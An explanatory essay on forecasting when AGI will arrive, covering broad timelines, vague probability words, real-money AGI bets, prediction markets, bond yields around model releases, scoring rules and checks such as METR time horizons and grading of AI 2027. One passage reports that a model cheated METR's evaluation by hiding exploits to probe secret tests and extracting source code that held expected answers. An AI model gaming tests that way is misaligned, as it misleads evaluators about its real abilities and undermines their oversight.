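In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that any single year is a bad summary, and that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast gives almost no chance that those with other views are closer to the truth. The other is that many people known for naming early or late dates have broad distributions themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms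 the world was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms. Alexander's quantiles can be split the same way if he spreads his probability evenly within each period.

| Presidential term | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Alexander, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 29% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 14% |
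| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 12% |
| Later or never | 24% | 45% |

Their medians are four years apart, 2030 and 2034, but they gave almost the same probability to the current term. An official deciding what to do before 2029 would have heard nearly the same forecast from both. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because their definitions differed and Kokotajlo was forecasting a more capable AI than Alexander was.

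Presidential terms also show why planning for the median, or for the most likely period, can be a mistake. Kokotajlo's forecast made the next term the most likely, but gave the others a combined 65% chance. Ord applies the same reasoning to his own work. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, which he couldn't have worked out from his median of 2038 alone.

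Ord's first reason is stronger than his second, which depends on what particular people believed in early 2026. Under the first, a forecaster with much better evidence than others can still reasonably be more confident than they are. Someone with a broad distribution may also reasonably spend more effort on the early years than the probability of those years alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Ord recommends this for governments, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be doing it too much.

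### What people hear in "likely"

Many people who ask when AGI will arrive don't want a distribution, and they may find "some time between 2030 and 2040" too vague to be useful. To use a forecast given as three quantiles, they would first have to learn what a quantile is. A single year is easy to remember and repeat, so journalists and forecasters keep using one. Ord worries that listeners hear "four years" as "three to five years", and treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

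For a general audience, he would rather say that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This replaces the numbers with words that people interpret differently. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's clarification pointed to the classic discussion of this problem by Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst.

In 1951, Kent's office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

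Readers can misinterpret probability words even when the words have fixed definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports. Whether a word meant a probability above or below 50%, the volunteers tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their figures were more accurate when the sentence included a numerical range beside the word. Official definitions also differ. "Likely" means at least 66% to the IPCC but 55% to 80% to American intelligence agencies.

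The November post by Lifland and colleagues has the same weakness. It says that a Superhuman AI Researcher "will likely arrive" in 2027 but gives no probability in that sentence, although it does give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 85%. Adamczewski's "unlikely (20%)" avoids the problem by adding one number, which readers can understand without knowing what a quantile is.

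## Do real bets and market prices reveal what people believe about AI dates?

Betting real money gives people a reason to answer carefully, which the imagined bets in an interview do not. Several people have made real bets on how soon AI will transform the world. Someone who accepts such a bet to make money presumably thinks their probability of winning is higher than the share of the pot they put in.

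### Three offers and their odds

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year before that quarter. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%.

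The written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), cover most of what a clairvoyant would need to know to settle the bet. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth has to exceed the previous peak. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics start to include them. A neutral arbiter settles disputes. But the bet shows only that one side's probability is above 20% and the other's is below it, not how far. Someone could also expect AGI by 2030 and still take Moll's side, because the economy might take longer to respond.

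In January 2025, Vasco Grilo offered an even-money bet in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* He would pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and receive $10,000 if it didn't. The question describes an AI that can match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sports. Even money implies a 50% probability, and Grilo would move the deadline later for anyone with a later median. He contacted several prominent people who worry about AI, without success, and suspected that people declined because they didn't really believe in short timelines.

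Scott Alexander gave AGI by 2027 a 25% chance, and in June 2026 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that he should then be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000. At 25%, that bet has an average gain of zero, so Alexander could turn it down without contradicting himself. The commenter also wanted to bet on a different event, a collapse in knowledge-work employment by the end of 2027. Alexander had given only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Another commenter multiplied the two 25% figures and got a 1 in 16 chance of this happening by 2030, which means fair odds of 15 to 1 against.

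In what appears to be his own reply, Alexander doubted that employment would collapse at all, because AI already wrote more than 90% of code and the market for programmers had barely changed. He said he would probably take someone else's better odds instead.

### When the winnings are worth less

All three probabilities assume that a dollar is worth the same whoever turns out to be right. Suppose instead that winnings are worth v times as much in the world where AI comes early as in the world where it doesn't. Someone on the early side who risks S dollars to win W dollars then breaks even at

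$$p = \frac{S}{S + vW}.$$

| Bet | Dollar keeps its full value | Half its value | A tenth of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moll, 4 to 1 | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| Challenge to Alexander, 3 to 1 | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| Grilo's offer, even money | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The last column suits someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone or make money obsolete. That person could see a 90% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 and still refuse Grilo's offer. Winnings can also be worth more than usual. A programmer who expects AI to take her job might accept the challenge to Alexander even if she thought the chance was below 25%, because the $3,000 would arrive when she needed it.

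The risk that the loser won't pay has the same effect as a fall in the value of money. If a winner on the early side had only an 80% chance of collecting from Grilo, while Grilo was certain to collect, the early side would need a 56% chance of winning to break even. Grilo therefore sets the deadline at the other person's 60% quantile, which would give that person an average gain of 8% of the stake. In the growth bet, neither side has deposited any money, so payment depends on the losers' concern for their reputations.

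The two sides may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Grilo's offer uses a Metaculus question about how long superintelligence will take to follow "weakly general" AI. A commenter pointed out that the vague starting point could prevent a clear answer even after superintelligence arrives, in which case nobody pays. Superintelligence could also arrive in 2027 but go unrecognised until 2030, after those betting on an early date had paid. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a simpler arrangement, in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if there is a year of dramatic economic change by the end of 2044, and Caplan, his opponent, decides whether it is plausible that there was one.

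Bets on nearer events avoid some of these problems because they pay out while money still has its usual value. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur by the end of 2025. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that they would very likely lose. He said his timelines had been too long and he hadn't noticed that past trends already pointed to a loss.

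### Dates on prediction platforms

Manifold, which hosts that market, uses play money. Metaculus uses no money, and its users draw their own probability curves over dates to earn points and a reputation for accuracy. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, stress that Metaculus is not a betting market, and they expect its forecasts to react more slowly to news than financial prices do.

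The main Metaculus question on "general" AI, which has a median of November 2030, requires a single system to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The system must also have general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. The "weakly general" question, which has a median of September 2027, doesn't require robotic abilities. One commenter on Grilo's offer thought a system could meet all the conditions of the weaker question and still clearly lack general intelligence.

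Play money and reputation can still reward careful work, but they may lose their value in the same futures as real money. A forecaster who expects AGI to end normal life has little reason to care about a score they would receive afterwards. Agreement between platforms is also weak evidence if their users read the same news and each other's forecasts. According to MIRI, the curves on Metaculus and Manifold in 2025 both peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

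On real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a given date. The prices of contracts with successive dates for the same event give points on a cumulative curve.

These prices are less informative about distant dates, because bettors must lock up their stakes for years. Suppose Ruth, who gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2030, could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest. A guaranteed dollar in four years is worth 85 cents to her now, so she would pay at most 21 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. She would pay at most 64 cents for the opposite contract, which is available at that price only when the first contract costs at least 36 cents. If the first contract costs between 21 and 36 cents, she does better by leaving her money in the bank, and the market price does not reflect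 her estimate.

### A thousand dollars now, two thousand later

Winnings are hard to collect after a catastrophe, so bets on one are usually paid in advance. The person who expects no early catastrophe pays first, and the other repays a larger sum if the deadline passes without one. In January 2017 Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface.

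Each man stands to gain or lose $100, so the implied probability looks like 50%. Caplan, though, considers it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because $100 invested at that rate would also double in 13 years. If p is the probability that the world ends in time and r is the real interest rate, betting is better for him than investing when

$$(1-p) \times \$200 > (1-p) \times \$100 \times (1+r)^{13}.$$

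If the world ends, Caplan can't use either the winnings from the bet or the returns from investing the money instead. The expected value of each therefore includes the factor 1 − p, where p is his probability that the world ends. That factor cancels when he compares them, so his choice doesn't reveal his opinion about AI. Yudkowsky's acceptance isn't much more informative. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning record to save the world.

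The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. To see the answer, suppose Edith, who expects AGI early, receives $1,000 now and repays $2,000 in five years if AGI hasn't come. If she borrowed the $1,000 at 8% a year instead, she would owe

$$\$1{,}000 \times 1.08^5 = \$1{,}469.$$

The table gives her average repayment under each arrangement. In the last column, AGI makes debts irrelevant, either because it kills her or because money no longer matters.

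| Her probability of AGI within five years | Bet | Loan, if she must still repay after AGI | Loan, if debts cease to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,800 | $1,469 | $1,322 |
| 25% | $1,500 | $1,469 | $1,102 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,469 | $735 |
| 75% | $500 | $1,469 | $367 |

If debts no longer matter after AGI, the loan is cheaper for Edith at every probability, because she repays either one only if AGI doesn't arrive, and she repays less on the loan. If debts still matter, the bet is cheaper once her probability of AGI exceeds about 27%. So a prepaid bet makes more sense for someone who expects courts and banks to keep working after AGI than for someone who expects AGI to end the world, even though people designed it for the second case.

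### Who should accept

Someone who can borrow cheaply may refuse a prepaid bet even if they are almost certain that the world is about to end. One reader, who expected superintelligence to be bad news, told Grilo that they would need to receive the $10,000 up front. They wouldn't promise to repay $20,000 but would start to consider $15,000. Over four years, repaying $20,000 amounts to real interest of 19% a year, and repaying $15,000 amounts to 11%.

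The bet makes more sense for people who can't get an ordinary loan. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, at the request of its supporter Greg Colbourn. Colbourn agreed to pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Grilo or any of his heirs were still alive. That amounts to about 21% a year in real terms. In the comments on Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn explained that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise and he might lose his collateral.

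He also accepted because he thought the money would do more than twice as much good at PauseAI immediately as in 2028, and because he wanted to show publicly that he took the danger seriously. A commenter objected that bets made for publicity are worse evidence of what people believe. This is a fair criticism of inferring Colbourn's probability from his odds, though his public statements leave little doubt that he is worried. In the same discussion, he put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%.

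Grilo took the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay. He calculated that the bet would earn him more than investing in shares if he received at least 60% of what Colbourn owed. Securing the debt against Colbourn's property or savings would reduce the risk but defeat much of the bet's purpose, because if Colbourn could set aside €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he could give €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself and keep the rest.

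Colbourn has since made a similar bet with Caplan, who paid him $250 in 2026 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met anyone who expects AI to destroy the world and says they are borrowing heavily to enjoy the years that remain. He thinks people who took that view seriously would obviously do so.

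A person who doubts that they will be alive in 2032 does have less reason to save for retirement. But someone who gives doom a 50% chance must still repay their debts if it doesn't happen, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about luxuries. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, suggested trades that would be more useful to such a person. He would pay someone with longer timelines now, in return for a two-hour discussion or for a promise to admit publicly that he had been right if they later came to agree with him.

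### What early AI should do to interest rates

If many people expected AI to make them rich or kill them, and therefore saved less and borrowed more, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to look for AI forecasts in bond prices. A common textbook formula for the real interest rate is

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g,$$

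where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual probability of an event such as extinction that would make savings useless, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% would raise the interest rate by 18 percentage points. An extinction risk of 2% a year would raise it by 2 points.

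In principle, the prices of bonds of different lengths could show investors' cumulative probabilities over time. Suppose that, AI aside, investors want a real return of 2% a year on a bond that makes a single payment at the end of its term. If they see a 10% chance that the payment will be useless to them in ten years and a 50% chance in 30, they will pay 10% less for a ten-year bond and half as much for a 30-year one, raising the yields to about 3.1% and 4.4%.

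In 2023, however, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility is hard to rule out because an investor who spots the error profits only once other investors agree. That might take years, and by then the profit might not be worth much.

The formula may also be wrong about AI. If people become less sure how much they will be able to consume, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that growth makes a saved dollar less valuable if it only gives people more of what they already own, but could make it more valuable if it brings new goods. Someone who expected to be able to buy a treatment for ageing in 2040 might start saving for it now.

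Even the direction of the effect depends on the model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households' wealth determines how much AI labour they control, and that competition for this wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. A later paper by the same economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives households different shares of the gains from AI. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, as in the example above, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

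### Bond yields around thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates respond to AI news. Their first version, from 2025, covered major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

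Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found that chance alone would produce such large movements about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days on either side.

They then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for general AI had moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around the time of the release. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where the chance figures were 0.7% and 4%. Leaving out any one date made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios could make the result statistically insignificant.

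The yield movements are good evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but they are the opposite of what the textbook model predicts, which is that good news about AI raises yields. Taken literally, a simple version of that model implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects large and list explanations that don't require pessimism about growth. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets. AI may also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, an explanation associated with Howard Kung, who co-wrote *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

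The type of model seems to matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download. None of the explanations so far accounts for why yields fell when the Metaculus median moved earlier but didn't rise when it moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the median didn't reflect some of the news. Even the releases that pushed it later seem, on average, to have raised forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040.

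## How can a forecast of a date be checked before the date arrives?

Bets and bond prices can show what people believe about a date, but not whether they are right. The simplest test is to wait for the event and measure how far off each forecast was. Nobody can do that yet for AGI, but the scores that statisticians use once outcomes are known also show which parts of a forecast people can check early.

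### If AGI arrives in 2032

Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2032, and a scorer grades Ruth's three quantiles. The standard penalty for a quantile is the pinball loss, which *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) traces to a 1978 paper by Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett. If q is the stated date, y the actual date and τ the probability attached to the quantile, the penalty is

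$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.25 for each year the event comes after the stated date and 0.75 for each year it comes before. For the median, the penalty is 0.5 per year in either direction.

| Quantile | Ruth's date | AGI came | Cost per year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
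| 25% | End of 2030 | 2 years later | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | End of 2035 | 3 years earlier | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 75% | End of 2050 | 18 years earlier | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Total | | | | 6.5 |

Most of Ruth's penalty comes from her 75% quantile, 2050, even though a 75% quantile should fall after the event three times out of four. Nora, a bolder invented forecaster whose quantiles were the ends of 2030, 2032 and 2035, would have a total penalty of only 1.25. Ruth's more cautious forecast would do better than Nora's if AGI came late. If it had arrived at the end of 2060, Ruth's penalty would be 27.5 and Nora's 40.25.

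### Why an honest date has the lowest expected penalty

Before the event, Ruth can ask whether she would gain by shading her 25% quantile. Moving it one day later adds 0.75 of a day to her penalty if AGI has already arrived by then, and removes 0.25 of a day if it hasn't. At the end of 2030, where her probability is 25%, these effects cancel:

$$0.25 \times 0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.$$

If she had named the end of 2028, when her probability that the event will have happened is 10%, moving the date a day later would lower her expected penalty by 0.15 of a day. If she had named the end of 2032, when her probability is 35%, moving it a day later would raise her expected penalty by 0.10 of a day. In general, the change per day is F(q) − τ, her true probability for the stated date minus the probability in the question, so her expected penalty is lowest when the two probabilities are equal.

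*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a score as proper if forecasters cannot lower their expected penalty, by their own beliefs, by reporting a forecast other than the one they hold.

Simpler schemes fail this test. If Ruth won a fixed prize whenever AGI arrived by her stated date, she would name the latest date allowed. Kiefer shows that the usual scores for probabilities have the same flaw when used to elicit a date. He also proves that the pinball loss stays proper if the scorer replaces the date with any increasing function of it, such as the logarithm of the wait. On that scale, a wait twice as long as the stated one incurs the same penalty whether the stated wait was 4 years or 40. 2050 then accounts for about half of Ruth's penalty instead of 70%.

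If the event never happened, every forecaster's penalty would be infinite. The scorer can avoid this by choosing a cutoff, such as the end of 2100, and counting "never" or any later date as the cutoff date, as the restricted mean does. Ruth's best answers for quantiles before 2100 stay the same.

### Scores for the whole curve

Checking only three quantiles leaves much of a curve untested. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes two proper scores that use the whole curve.

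The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast's density at the date when the event happens, and the penalty grows as that density shrinks. Ruth gave 2032 a probability of 5%, for a penalty of 3.0 using natural logarithms. If she had put 10 of her 25 percentage points for 2031–2035 on 2031 and divided the rest equally among the other four years, 2032 would have had 3.75% and the penalty would have been about 3.3. Her pinball losses would not have changed.

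The continuous ranked probability score compares the forecast's cumulative curve with the correct value at every date, which is 0% before the event and 100% afterwards. It squares the gap at each date and adds up the squares, so it penalizes probability placed a year away from the event less than probability placed 30 years away. Averaging the pinball loss over all quantiles gives the same score, apart from a factor of two.

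This score is useful before the event happens because each date can be scored as it passes. If 2030 ends without AGI, Ruth's squared error for that date is 0.25², or about 0.06. Someone who gave 80% has an error of 0.64, which won't change whatever happens later.

### What each passing year tests

Suppose a reader initially gives equal credence to Ruth, Nora and Ruth's colleague whose median is 2060. That colleague gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance by the end of 2035. The reader then adjusts their credence in each forecaster in proportion to the probability that forecaster gave to what happened.

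| What happens | Ruth | Nora | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| No AGI by the end of 2035 | 32% | 16% | 52% |
| AGI arrives during 2032 | 24% | 61% | 15% |

Four years without AGI can't distinguish Ruth's forecast from Nora's, because they gave the same probability for 2030. After nine years, Nora has lost half her credence, but Ruth has almost exactly what she started with. Ruth's forecast allowed for a long wait, so the wait counts against her only in comparison with people who expected a longer one. Someone who had given AGI a 99% chance of arriving by 2030 would have lost nearly all their credence.

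None of these outcomes would show whether Ruth is well calibrated, because 25% could be a sensible number whether or not the event happens. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. Even with 20 unrelated events that each have a 25% chance, eight or more will happen about one time in ten by luck alone, so a forecaster who gave each event 25% could still be well calibrated if 40% of them happened. Forecasts about AI in the same year are also closely related, so one surprise can make all of them wrong.

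### The panel's 3.4 hours

Forecasters can build a longer track record on questions that resolve within months. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, by the end of 2026. The longest time horizon on record at that standard was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

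On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. So more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts had expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still had Mythos Preview as its latest entry in August. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduced METR's 80% chart, which ended with the same model at 4 hours. The experts' median is still slightly too high by the first figure, but already too low by the 4 hours in Naam's chart.

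Newer models have probably gone well beyond both figures. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam compares estimates from that pattern with company data, and the comparison implies horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's model and 6 for Google's. If these estimates are about right, the panel's experts predicted roughly half the actual horizon. The median forecast date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030 among the experts, 2028 among the superforecasters and 2037 among the public, but an AI may have reached it in 2026.

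But an estimate from another index is not a measurement, and time horizons have become difficult to measure. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating. The model had hidden exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests, and in another task it had extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic set-up. A clairvoyant asked for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have to ask whether to count those runs as successes, count them as failures or exclude them. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that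 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Even the published figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put Mythos Preview between 4 and 4.6 hours. The difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours is therefore weak evidence about how well the experts understand AI, although it could decide who wins a forecasting contest.

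### Cotra's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model and now works at METR, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one she put at about 20%. She scored the predictions in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

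| Area | 80% task | By 13 August | 20% task | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Yes | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player after 50 hours | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No, by a wide margin |
| Video | Coherent 4-minute film | Close | Festival-style film of over 10 minutes | No |
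| Making games | Two-hour visual novel | Probably | Ten-hour text adventure of high quality | No |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Paper fit for a top journal or conference | Yes "in spirit" |

If Cotra was well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December. By August it had completed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, and the video task was on course to become the fourth easier one. Those totals would match the expected ones, but she concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

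A yes-or-no forecast for "by the end of the year" gets the same score whether the success comes in May or December. The score also can't show that the Olympiad problem was clearly solved, while whether the visual novel succeeded was a matter of opinion. A date forecast for each task would have captured the difference in speed.

The mathematics paper shows how much scoring can depend on judgment. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the prediction. Another scorer could have marked the prediction "no" and given her credit for none of the harder tasks.

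### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* can be checked before its date arrives because it also predicts what will happen in the months along the way, which most forecasts do not. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) divides each quantity's actual rate of progress by the predicted rate, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than the predicted June. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

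Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the story's pace. By August 2026, with more data and some changes of method, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

They turn a pace into a date by stretching the calendar. The story takes 1.75 years to get from its publication in April 2025 to full coding automation at the start of 2027. At a fraction m of that pace, the date is

$$2025.25 + \frac{1.75}{m}.$$

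A pace of 90% gives March 2027, 75% gives mid-2027 and 60% gives early 2028, assuming the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for this slowdown moved the estimated start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028.

The estimated pace depends on choices that have little to do with AI. Grouping the predictions by category before averaging gave 58% to 66% in February. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse guide. Changing the pace from 58% to 84% moves the formula's date by 11 months. They also found that METR's 80% time horizon was about on schedule compared with a typical curve from their original model (1.04 times its pace), but about a third too slow compared with the curve they had published, which contained an error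 (0.66 times its pace).

In August, AI's speedup of AI research was one of the slower quantities, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its value at the start of the story. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged it to be five months ahead of the story. That change probably came more from new evidence than from three months of progress. The evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put overall progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the true rate is near 1.3 times, the five-month lead disappears.

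### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

A good record on such questions helps in judging forecasts of AGI dates only if the questions measure something that matters for AGI. Naam argues that questions about time horizons largely don't. Internal data suggest that AI at OpenAI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability only when they would take a person up to about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google, the limit is about 9 minutes. The benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI's model is 33 times its 16-minute figure. Closing that gap would take five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, but Naam finds that the horizon on real tasks has been growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

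METR partly agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it compares them to the work of a new hire who doesn't know the project. It also says an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate every job.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks look more favourable. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These numbers are compatible with Naam's, since agents can finish many long tasks while failing too many medium ones to reach 80%. A forecaster could therefore have predicted either measure correctly and been badly wrong about the other.

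The LEAP panel's forecasts also suggest that checking a near-term forecast can be of little help in judging a distant one. Superforecasters expected an 8-hour time horizon two years earlier than the experts did, and theirs looks like the better forecast. But their median for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, only three years before the experts' 2050. Whichever group is right about time horizons, the result will be weak evidence for either AGI date, because both dates depend far more on what happens after AI masters well-defined software tasks.

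How much a near-term result should change an AGI forecast depends on how much the probability of that result differs between fast and slow progress. Suppose Ruth gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She puts the chance at 80% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, so she must consider fast progress about 21% likely. Suppose also that next year's score on some benchmark has an 80% chance of being high if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. A high score should then raise her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 to about 35%, and a low one should reduce it to about 16%. If a high score were equally likely either way, it should not change her forecast.

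After seeing her own results, Cotra declined to mechanically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes, partly because she had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. Forecasters missed by more on the speed-up of AI research, which is more relevant because faster research brings every later milestone closer. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas Lifland and colleagues derived 1.7 times from METR's report.

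### When should a forecast move?

Forecasters who publish repeatedly can also be checked against themselves. Before the benchmark score comes out, Ruth gives a 48.6% chance to a high one. Her expected probability of AGI by 2030 after seeing it is

$$0.486 \times 34.7\% + 0.514 \times 15.8\% = 25\%,$$

exactly what it is now. This holds for any coherent forecaster and any coming evidence. If Ruth expected the evidence to raise her 25% on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

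FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) says that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, which is slightly too strong. Ruth could be 90% sure that her 25% will rise to 27%, provided that she sees a 10% chance of it falling to 7%, because the probability-weighted average is still 25%. The post's author later admits to having a fair idea of the direction of the next update, and should make that change at once if no large move in the opposite direction is possible.

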